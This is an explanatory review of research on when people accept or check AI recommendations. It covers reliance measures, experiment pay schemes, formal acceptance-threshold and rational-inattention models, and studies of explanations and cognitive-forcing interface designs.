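# Accepting or checking AI recommendations when speed and accuracy are rewarded

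## How people use an AI recommendation and how experiments measure it

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. A doctor may use it to diagnose a patient, or a judge to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The person can accept the recommendation as it is or spend time checking it. Their choice depends on how good they think the AI is, what they gain from a right answer, what they lose from a mistake, and how long checking takes. Researchers have studied this choice mainly through online experiments in which paid participants do tasks with known correct answers.

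*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the choice between accepting and checking in a simple form. Participants see a photograph that visual noise has made hard to recognise, with the AI's label for the object and a rating of the AI's confidence, from very low to very high. They can submit that label at once, or move to a screen with 16 possible labels, where the AI's suggestion no longer appears, and choose one themselves. Under the standard pay, each correct label earns 6 pence. A five-minute countdown covers all 30 photographs, an average of ten seconds each, so someone who studies a hard one for half a minute loses the time for two others.

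### Accept, solve or look further

The participant in this experiment can either accept the AI's label or solve the case themselves. Outside the laboratory, people can usually also seek more information before deciding, for example by reading an explanation, opening a source or asking a colleague. Some experiments allow this too. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes an on-demand arrangement, in which the extra information is the AI's advice and the person decides whether to ask for it.

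Solving the task or looking further takes time, attention or money that a person would save by accepting the recommendation. Often this means real mental work, but researchers can also set a price. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked participants to sort objects from an imaginary assembly line into defective and not defective. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to sort the objects. Participants could accept the AI's verdict or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

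Whatever the person does, the advice is either right or wrong, and they either follow it or reject it. There are four outcomes:

- following right advice, which is appropriate reliance;
- following wrong advice, which is over-reliance;
- rejecting right advice, which is under-reliance;
- rejecting wrong advice, which is also appropriate reliance.

A person who rejects the AI's wrong label can still answer incorrectly, because with 16 labels on offer they may pick another wrong one. Following wrong advice can also be a reasonable choice. Someone who accepts advice that is right nine times in ten will be misled one time in ten, but may have had no better option. Holstein and colleagues therefore define "overreliance" as accepting the AI's answer when one's own judgement would have led to a better result. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that earlier research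 used the word both in this sense and for any acceptance of wrong advice, so it may describe different behaviour in different papers.

### Trust and reliance

The distinction between relying too much and too little is older than current AI. In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Misuse can lead operators to stop monitoring a system properly. They found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse.

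Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, and most later work follows their distinction. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, and reliance as a behaviour. They linked the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. Trust therefore guides reliance but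 does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

In those examples, a shortage of time and effort reduces reliance. When a recommendation is already on the screen, the same shortage can increase it. Accepting the recommendation with a click is less work than checking it, so a person in a hurry may accept advice that they do not particularly trust.

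*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust and reliance separately. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI on an 11-point scale. In one group, medical doctors made diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

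Trust therefore predicted reliance, but measuring trust was a poor substitute for observing reliance, since even highly trusting doctors rejected about three quarters of the wrong diagnoses. The comparison is also correlational, because the doctors' trust could rise and fall with the AI's record and the study did not assign them a level of trust.

### Advice first and answer first

The timing of the advice affects what an experiment can measure. Participants may see the recommendation together with the problem (advice first), or commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation and then have the chance to revise it (answer first). Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used both arrangements for the same task, a series of logic puzzles in which participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens.

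Most studies of appropriate reliance use answer first. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found that 20 used answer first and 4 used advice first, with some using both. Researchers prefer answer first because they cannot see whether the advice changed anyone's mind without an initial answer.

Having participants answer first has a serious drawback for studying speed, though. Once they have worked out their own answer, accepting the AI's no longer saves them that work. Most of these studies therefore show how people revise a judgement, but provide much less evidence about when people skip making one.

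### Three measures, three figures

Researchers have counted reliance in at least three ways that matter here.

- *Agreement with wrong advice* is the share of wrong recommendations that match the person's final answer. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance like this, and included recommendations that were acceptable but not the best available.
- *Switching to wrong advice* requires a first answer. It covers only cases where that answer differed from a wrong recommendation, and gives the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason used this measure.
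- *Accepting without trying to solve* is the share of all cases in which the person submits the AI's answer and makes no attempt of their own. This is how Holstein and colleagues defined reliance.

An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. A person handles 100 cases, each with two possible answers. For each case, they note a quick first guess and then see the AI's answer, which is right in 80 of the cases. They then either press "accept" or work the case through properly before answering.

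| AI's advice and the person's first guess | Cases | Pressed "accept" | Worked it through, gave the AI's answer | Worked it through, gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, guess the same | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Advice right, guess different | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Advice wrong, guess the same | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Advice wrong, guess different | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 37 | 19 |

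The person ends up with the AI's answer in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, so agreement with wrong advice is 55%. In 12 of those 20 cases, the person's first guess differs from the AI's answer, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 4 of the 12, so switching to wrong advice is 33%. The person accepts the recommendation without trying to solve the problem in 44% of all cases and in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong.

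The agreement figure is the highest because it includes seven cases in which the person had already guessed the same wrong answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement measures in general cannot separate reliance from a person's own judgement that happens to match the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by formally defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the same position and distinguishes four outcomes of an initial disagreement, according to who was right and whether the person changed their answer.

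The choice of measure matters even more for under-reliance. The person in the example rejects right advice 10 times. That is 12.5% of all 80 right recommendations, which looks minor, but 50% of the 20 cases where the person's first guess differed from the right advice. The second calculation is close to a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review adopted. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice, here 10 out of 20. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice, here 8 out of 12.

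A switching measure leaves out cases in which the person and the AI initially agreed, so it cannot capture the checks that the person skipped because of that agreement. In the example, this excludes 68 of the 100 cases. Both were wrong at first in eight of them, and the person worked through three of those eight and found the mistake in one. The AI's apparent confirmation may have contributed to the seven remaining errors.

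Counting how often people accept the advice without trying to solve the problem detects skipped checks, but it measures effort rather than error. The advice was right in 36 of the 44 cases in which the person pressed "accept". The measure also leaves out people who choose to solve the problem and then give the AI's answer anyway, whether they reached it independently or remembered it. A fall in this figure is an improvement only if the extra effort went to cases where it could help.

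All three measures assume one recommendation and one final answer. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way. Reliance on a chatbot is harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a reply can be partly right, a user may adopt its argument but reject its conclusion, and the chatbot's influence can build up over many turns. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text users keep and whether they check sources. Researchers could learn more about everyday use of AI from such measures, but the experiments on pay and time mostly concern single recommendations with a right answer.

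### How experiments reward speed and accuracy

Experimenters have to give participants some reason to care about the result, usually money. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, examined 97 studies of human-AI decision-making that recruited online workers. Base pay appeared in 83 of them and a bonus in 52. Most bonuses depended on performance, usually measured by accuracy. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results.

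The most common incentive is payment for correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason paid 10 cents for each correct final answer, on top of a fixed sum. Other studies in Kaur and colleagues' review paid a lump sum to anyone above a threshold, such as $5 for accuracy over 65%, or checked one randomly chosen answer and paid if it was right. When the number of cases is fixed, these schemes reward accuracy directly and speed only indirectly, because a participant who finishes sooner earns the same money in less time.

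That indirect reward can be considerable. In Srinivasan and Thomason's science question task, laypeople were right 67% of the time without help, and the better of the two simulated AIs was right 71% of the time. Over 30 questions, a participant who clicked through the first answers at random and then always took that AI's advice could expect a bonus of $2.13, compared with $2.01 for one who worked out every answer and ignored the AI.

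A penalty for errors lowers the expected reward for accepting AI recommendations without checking them. In the assembly-line game of Bansal and colleagues, accepting the AI's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The AI was initially right 80% of the time, so always accepting had an expected value of zero, the same as always choosing the alternative, "compute". Players could make money only by learning when the AI tended to fail. Such a penalty does not reward speed, and in tasks where checking takes time, it gives people a reason to go more slowly.

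Participants can earn more by working faster when they are paid per correct answer in a session of fixed length. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, they lose a chance to earn 6 pence for each photograph they don't reach. A quick wrong answer earns nothing, and participants who finish all thirty photographs can't earn more by working faster.

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, for a flat $7. Participants who worked faster could treat more aliens, but they didn't earn more or finish earlier. The instructions encouraged speed, and half the participants also saw two timers on the screen. One showed the time left in the session. The other counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. Going over 60 seconds had no consequence, though the timer kept counting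 into negative numbers.

A strict deadline, after which the case closes, would be a harder constraint, but it would only limit how long a person can spend on a case, and the person would earn nothing extra for finishing early.

Swaroop and colleagues also offered $3 to the top performer in each condition. A prize like this rewards speed if participants are ranked by the number of correct answers, but favours slow, careful work if they are ranked by the percentage correct. Either way, it is a weak incentive for most people. With roughly 45 participants in each condition with AI help, the average participant could expect about 7 cents from the prize, and anyone who felt sure of not coming first had no financial reason to try for it.

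## Formal models of when to accept, solve or look further

Researchers model a rational person as either accepting the AI's recommendation or solving the problem themselves, depending on which has the higher expected value after allowing for effort. In these models, people who know exactly how reliable the AI is will sometimes accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement.

### The acceptance threshold

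*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic model. A person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The person then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the problem, with probability a of being right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses β. Solving also subtracts λ for effort, whatever the result, while accepting subtracts nothing.

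If p is the AI's confidence, the expected value of accepting is

p − (1 − p)β

and the expected value of solving is

a − (1 − a)β − λ.

Setting accepting to be at least as good as solving, and collecting the terms, gives the rule:

accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If solving took no effort, the person would accept whenever the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were. Effort lowers the break-even accuracy. A heavier penalty raises it again, because turning a wrong answer into a right one gains the reward and avoids the penalty, which together are worth 1 + β.

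In their main case, Bansal and colleagues assume that the person never makes a mistake (a = 1), the penalty for an error equals the reward (β = 1), and solving takes effort worth half the reward (λ = 0.5). The threshold for accepting is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. At 75% confidence, accepting is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and solving is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Even someone who is always right should therefore accept advice that is wrong a fifth of the time. The threshold rises to 87.5% with a penalty of 3, and to about 92% with a penalty of 5. If the penalty is 1 but the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold is 55%.

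The rule works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the AI reports 80% confidence but is right in only 60% of those cases, the person in the main case would accept the answer, expecting a payoff of 0.6, but would get 0.2 on average. Solving the problem themselves would have brought 0.5.

In the model, the person is also equally accurate on every case. In practice, cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the person too. If the person's accuracy falls to 60% on those cases, the threshold for them falls from 75% to 35%, and low AI confidence is no longer a good reason to take over.

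Bansal and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. People often combine the AI's answer with their own evidence instead of choosing one or the other, and they may judge the AI by features of the case. For example, a driver may learn to override Tesla's Autopilot in sun glare. Bansal and colleagues also warn that the policy they studied could be dangerous in practice, because a person who stops thinking whenever the AI is confident will miss failures that nobody has seen before.

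### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

Under the threshold rule, the AI's accuracy matters only in the cases where the person accepts its answer, because the person ignores any answer given with confidence below the threshold. An invented example with the same payoffs (a = 1, β = 1, λ = 0.5) compares two well-calibrated AIs over 100 cases. One is 74% confident about every case, and the other is 95% confident about half of them and 50% confident about the rest.

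| | Same confidence throughout | High confidence on half |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 74% | 72.5% |
| Cases the person accepts | 0 | 50 |
| Cases the person solves | 100 | 50 |
| Right final answers, on average | 100 | 97.5 |
| Total value after penalties and effort | 50 | 70 |

In this model, the better teammate is the AI that gives the higher value after subtracting the person's effort. The less accurate AI is better here because it saves the person half the work, though it leads to a few more mistakes. Somebody who saw only the final answers would prefer the more accurate AI.

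Developers usually train a classifier with an objective called log-loss, which rewards accuracy across all cases. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the expected value of the team, using a simulated person who followed the threshold exactly. On a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points, called Scenario1, this cut the accuracy of a simple linear model from 85.8% to 69.3%. The team's expected utility, their name for its expected value, rose from 0.524 to 0.626. A person working alone would have scored 0.5. (The paper's text gives 0.606 for the retrained model, but its tables list a gain of 0.102 three times, so 0.626 is almost certainly correct.)

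The gain shrank as the person became more accurate or the penalty for mistakes increased. On Scenario1, the gain was 0.324 when the person was right 80% of the time and 0.102 when they were always right. For a person who was always right, the gain fell to 0.02 with a penalty of 3 and to zero with a penalty of 5.

The results on real data are much weaker. The four datasets covered German credit applications, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility generally held steady or rose on these too, but the calculation gives credit for confidence as well as for being right. A person who accepts a right answer earns 1 whatever the AI's confidence, but the calculation counts that answer as 0.6 if the AI was 80% confident and 0.9 if it was 95% confident. A model can therefore score better by becoming more confident about answers it already gets right.

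When Bansal and colleagues added up the payoffs from actual right and wrong answers, the retrained models did worse on all four real datasets. On the credit-risk data, for example, the retrained linear model became uncertain about every case, which left all the work to the person. Expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500, but the actual payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500.

They then simplified each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the highest actual payoff. On new cases from the real datasets, the change in payoff ranged from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.007. The argument that a less accurate AI can be a better teammate is sound, and the synthetic data illustrate it, but these experiments give little evidence that developers could gain much from it in practice.

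### Stakes, effort and who bears the loss

Holstein and colleagues generalised the rule by letting the reward for a right answer take any value, γ. They write P_AI for the AI's chance of being right and P_H for the person's:

accept when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

How much effort lowers the threshold for accepting depends on its cost relative to the total at stake, γ + β. Take a person who is right 80% of the time, earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1.2p to avoid the effort of solving. The threshold is 0.8 − 1.2/6, or 60%. At that point, accepting is worth 3.6p on average (60% of 6p), and so is solving (4.8p less 1.2p for effort). If the reward rises to 60p and the effort cost stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.8 − 1.2/60, or 78%.

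Holstein and colleagues call the gap between the person's accuracy and the threshold a misalignment of incentives, and they treat accepting advice within that gap as over-reliance. But accepting seems reasonable for the person doing the work. If the AI is right 65% of the time, accepting at the lower rate of pay brings 3.9p per case, while solving brings 3.6p once effort is deducted.

The answer changes if somebody else bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose the person works for an organisation that gains 60p from each right answer and pays them 6p of it. Over 100 cases, accepting the 65% advice produces 65 right answers, and solving produces 80. By accepting, the worker loses 90p in pay but saves effort worth £1.20, so they gain 30p overall. The organisation loses 15 right answers worth £9 and saves only the 90p in pay. Counting the gains and losses of both, the worker should solve the case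 themselves whenever the advice is right less than 78% of the time, but at this pay they benefit from doing so only when it is right less than 60% of the time.

A patient or defendant may have even more at stake than the organisation and no influence over how the worker is paid. Holstein and colleagues accept that when the stakes are low, workers may legitimately prefer to save effort even if they lose a little accuracy. They argue that in healthcare and criminal justice, accuracy and fairness should come first whatever workers prefer.

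Paying more for right answers narrows the gap but never closes it, since the effort cost remains. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose a bonus, θ, that a person receives only for choosing to solve and getting the answer right. The threshold becomes

P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The second term is zero when θ = λ/P_H, so the person accepts only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. In the example, this bonus is 1.2p/0.8, or 1.5p. The person earns it in 80% of the cases they solve, so on average it exactly covers the 1.2p of effort. Someone who is right only half the time would need a bonus of 2.4p to cover the same effort.

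A bonus can also be too large. At 3p, the threshold in the example reaches 100%, and the worker would do better to solve a case than to accept advice that is right 99% of the time. Even the 1.5p bonus is slightly too large if the organisation should take the worker's effort into account. A bonus of 1.35p would bring the threshold to 78%, the level that is best for the worker and the organisation together.

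Employers would find these amounts hard to set because, as Holstein and colleagues note, effort and accuracy are difficult to observe and differ between people and tasks. The formula also depends on people doing the work before they claim the bonus, but they could choose to solve and then enter the AI's answer from memory. This is one reason the researchers' own test of the bonus matters.

### Time as the cost of solving

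In the example above, λ is a fixed weight on effort. When a person works against the clock, solving a case uses time they could have spent on something else, and the value of that time depends on how many cases are waiting.

In an invented example, a person has 300 seconds and earns the same amount for each correct answer, with no penalty for mistakes. Accepting the AI's answer takes 3 seconds, and the AI is right 65% of the time. Solving the problem takes 12 seconds, and the person is right 85% of the time.

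| Cases available | What the person does | Cases answered | Correct answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Accepts every case | 100 | 65 |
| Unlimited | Solves every case | 25 | 21.25 |
| 30 | Accepts every case | 30 | 19.5 |
| 30 | Solves until time runs out | 25 | 21.25 |
| 30 | Solves 23 and accepts 7 | 30 | 24.1 |

With unlimited cases, accepting produces about three times as many correct answers as solving, but it also produces 35 wrong answers, compared with fewer than 4 from solving. With 30 cases, a person who accepts everything finishes in 90 seconds and leaves 210 seconds unused. Solving a case takes nine seconds longer than accepting it, so the spare time is enough to solve 23 of the cases instead of accepting them.

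Psychologists who study speed and accuracy use the reward rate, the expected reward divided by the time it takes to earn it. Biologists apply the same reasoning to how long an animal should feed in one place before moving to the next. Here, accepting the AI's recommendation earns an average of 0.65 correct answers in 3 seconds, or 13 a minute, and solving the problem unaided earns 0.85 in 12 seconds, or 4.25 a minute.

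The reward rate also determines how much the acceptance rule should penalize the effort of solving. With unlimited cases, a person who spends nine extra seconds solving one case gives up an average of 1.95 correct answers from accepting advice on others, while solving raises the chance of a correct answer by only 0.20. Accepting yields more correct answers per second as long as the AI is right more than 0.85 × 3/12 of the time, or about 21%, so even advice that is wrong in three cases out of four would be worth accepting.

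A delay between cases reduces the advantage of accepting quickly. If each new case took ten seconds to load, accepting would take 13 seconds in all and solving 22, and the break-even accuracy would rise from 21% to 50%.

A penalty for mistakes has a similar effect. At the original speeds and with unlimited cases, accepting and solving earn the same when a wrong answer loses 1.4 times what a right one earns. With a larger penalty, solving every case is better. A scheme that rewards the number of correct answers and ignores wrong ones can therefore make it worthwhile to accept many recommendations unchecked, even if the person would be more accurate alone.

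People can also use their time better if the AI's confidence varies. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on 15 of the 30 cases and 40% of the time on the other 15, for an average of 65%. A person who can tell the two groups apart should accept the more reliable advice and solve the rest. They would average 26.25 correct answers in 225 seconds, compared with 24.1 in the full five minutes.

Holstein and colleagues made a calculation of this kind when they set the pay for their experiment. They assumed that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds and that people and the AI are each right half the time. In 300 seconds, a person who solved every photograph they reached would finish 15 and get 7.5 right, while a person who accepted the AI's label for all 30 would get 15 right. To make the two strategies pay equally, they set the bonus for solving equal to the basic reward.

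That calculation compares only the extremes. If accepting took almost no time, a participant could solve 15 photographs, accept the AI's label for the other 15 and answer all 30. Solving would not reduce the number answered until the participant tried to solve a sixteenth.

### Searching for more information after the advice

Looking further is worthwhile only if the information might change the answer and the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. Suppose a right answer earns 6p and opening a source costs 0.6p. If the source raises the chance of being right from 70% to 85%, it adds 0.9p to expected earnings, so the person should open it. Better advice can lead a sensible person to search less. If the AI's advice is already right 90% of the time and the source would raise that to 95%, opening it adds only 0.3p, which is less than it costs.

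Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied whether this reduction in searching can make final decisions worse. In their model, a person starts with beliefs about which of several possible states is true, such as whether a patient is ill. The AI's free advice changes those beliefs, and the person then decides how much more information to buy before acting. They know exactly how reliable the advice is and update their beliefs correctly.

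The cost of searching depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In most of the examples, Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. Economists call this approach rational inattention, because people consider the cost of attention when choosing how much to give.

The person tries to maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of the search. Chen and colleagues focus mainly on the value of the decision alone, which they call gross utility and use to measure decision quality. They do this because the searcher often bears the cost privately, while others see and judge only the result.

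### Two possible states

When there are only two possible states, advice never lowers decision quality on average. In the simplest case, the person must say which state is true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, analysed this case with Shannon costs. They showed that a person who searches stops on reaching a fixed level of certainty, and a person already beyond that level doesn't search. If a right answer is worth 1 and λ is now the payoff given up per unit of information, the level is e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1). For example, the level is 80% when λ is 0.72.

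If the advice makes the person more than 80% certain, they skip the search and are right more than 80% of the time. If it leaves them less certain than that, they search until they reach 80%. Someone who would have searched without the AI therefore cannot end up less accurate with it.

Good advice also does not reduce the accuracy of someone who was already 90% sure and would not have searched. It may sometimes lower their certainty to 60%, but they will then search until they are 80% sure. In other cases it must make them more certain, because beliefs after good advice average out to the beliefs before it. If the advice leaves them certain three quarters of the time and 60% sure otherwise, their accuracy after any search rises from 90% to 95%.

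Chen and colleagues proved that, with two states, the same protection holds for any set of actions and payoffs and for a wide family of search costs. A belief is then a single number between 0 and 1. Without search, a graph of decision quality against belief is convex, meaning it bends upwards. Searching replaces parts of the curve with straight lines between the beliefs at which the person stops searching, and the graph stays convex. Advice spreads the person's beliefs out around their starting point. Because the graph is convex, average decision quality after this spread is never lower than it was at the starting belief.

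In Boyacı and colleagues' model, machine input always improves overall accuracy but can increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also make people work harder when their attention is most limited, for instance under time pressure.

An invented example, calculated from the formulas in Boyacı and colleagues' proofs, shows both effects. Of 100 patients, 15 have a condition, and investigating takes enough effort that doctors stop at 80% certainty. Without an AI, a doctor is already 85% sure that each patient is healthy, so the doctor investigates nobody and misses all 15. Suppose an AI correctly clears 70 patients and flags the other 30, half of whom are ill. The doctor investigates those 30 and on average gets 24 right, misses 3 who are ill and wrongly diagnoses 3 who are healthy. Accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, but false positives rise from zero to three, and the doctor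 investigates 30 patients instead of none.

### How advice can lower decision quality

With three possible states, the protection can fail. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who belongs to one of three groups:

- low-risk patients, who make up 30% and gain 1 from treatment;
- patients for whom the treatment is contraindicated (medically inadvisable), who make up 60% and lose 3 from it;
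- severe cases, who make up 10% and gain 3.

Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of zero. Treating everyone would have an average payoff of −1.2 per patient, so a doctor with no further information would treat nobody. Without the AI, the doctor does better by running some diagnostic tests, and then treats about 44% of the low-risk patients, 1% of those who should not have the treatment and 86% of the severe cases.

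The AI identifies severe cases without error but cannot tell the other two groups apart. The doctor treats the severe cases at once. Among the remaining patients, one in three is low-risk and two in three would be harmed by treatment. Telling these groups apart perfectly would gain 0.33 per patient but cost 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that a partial search is not worth its cost either. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of these patients.

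The table gives the averages for 1,000 patients.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients treated (of 300) | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated patients treated (of 600) | 9 | 0 |
| Severe cases treated (of 100) | 86 | 100 |
| Total benefit to patients | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of the doctor's search | 244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 120 | 300 |

The benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, even though the AI makes no mistakes and the doctor uses its advice rationally. Without the AI, the chance of finding severe cases helps justify testing, which also identifies many low-risk patients who would gain from treatment. Once the AI has found the severe cases, the smaller gain for low-risk patients does not justify testing.

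Whether the AI has done harm depends on what the saved effort is worth. If the doctor can spend the time on other patients, the last row of the table is the better measure and the AI is a large improvement. If the saved time doesn't benefit patients, they are worse off. With Shannon costs, advice never lowers benefit minus cost, so the person searching has no reason to object to it. Chen and colleagues also constructed an example with a different measure of uncertainty in which both figures fall.

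A third state alone does not cause the problem. Boyacı and colleagues extended their result to three states with three matching answers and equal rewards, and accuracy still never fell. Chen and colleagues showed that, with Shannon costs, advice is safe for any number of categories when the task is to name the correct one and all are equally important. With three categories, it is safe even if some matter more than others. These results do not cover the treatment example because the doctor has only two actions for three kinds of patient, and the same action can do good or serious harm.

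Advice can lower decision quality with only four categories if they differ in importance. Chen and colleagues describe a triage task with three urgent categories, each worth 30 when correctly identified, and a routine one worth 5. Without the AI, the person concentrates on telling the urgent categories apart. In 80% of cases, the advice makes the routine category more likely, and the person mostly chooses it and searches less. Decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, a loss of only 0.6%, which is much smaller than in the treatment example. The researchers chose the numbers in both examples to illustrate what is possible, and the model cannot show how often real advice has this effect.

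More informative advice does not necessarily solve the problem. In another of their examples, the person can choose one of two risky actions, each worth 6 in the right state and −12 in the wrong one, or a safe action that is always worth 3. Without advice, the person searches, then usually takes a risky action, and averages 5.36. Half the time, a rough signal from the AI leaves the person in doubt about which risky action is right, and they mostly settle for the safe one. The average falls to 4.42. As the signal improves towards complete information, the average rises again, to about 5.72. An organisation that tested only a small improvement in its AI could therefore see worse decisions, even if a larger improvement would have helped.

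Making advice easier to understand can lower decision quality for the same reason. Chen and colleagues extended the model so that reading the AI's output also takes effort. In the treatment example, if reading the output takes no effort, the doctor uses the advice and stops testing, and 1,000 patients gain 300. If learning something from the AI takes more effort than learning it from a test, the doctor ignores the AI and tests as before, and the patients gain 364.

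## Experiments that vary the explanation

AI systems often give reasons for their recommendations. In several early experiments, people accepted as much wrong advice with these explanations as without them, or more. A useful explanation should reduce how much wrong advice people accept, because it makes advice easier to check. The person can look for a flaw in the reasons instead of working out the whole answer.

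### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. One group judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative, and a second did the same with 50 book reviews. A third answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

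The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while people in pilot tests scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. In most earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more also made them more accurate, even if they learned nothing from the explanation.

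Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence before answering, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer. Each correct review earned 5 cents, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%. Participants could not reach these thresholds by copying the AI.

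People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but the explanation did not add to this gain. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. The researchers also tried picking the highlighted text by hand and adding the case for the second most likely answer.

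The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on that task obvious and may then have learned to rely on it less.

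The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI and classified a sample of the replies. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 9% said they used them to skim the text and 5% to check the AI's reasoning. The experiment dates from 2021, and its AI systems were text classifiers that could not write their own arguments.

### Making people think before they use the advice

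If people rarely check explanations, one remedy is to interrupt the quick decision to accept. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this with 199 people online in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, then picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each replacement it suggested.

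Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs borrowed from "cognitive forcing" in medicine, where checklists and time-outs encourage doctors to reconsider a first impression:

- participants had to click a button to see the suggestion;
- participants answered first and saw the suggestion afterwards;
- participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

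The table gives the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the published averages and the fact that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
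| Right answers when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. They also appear to have reduced agreement with correct advice by about five percentage points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss offset most of the gain on wrong advice, and overall accuracy barely changed. Even with these designs, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

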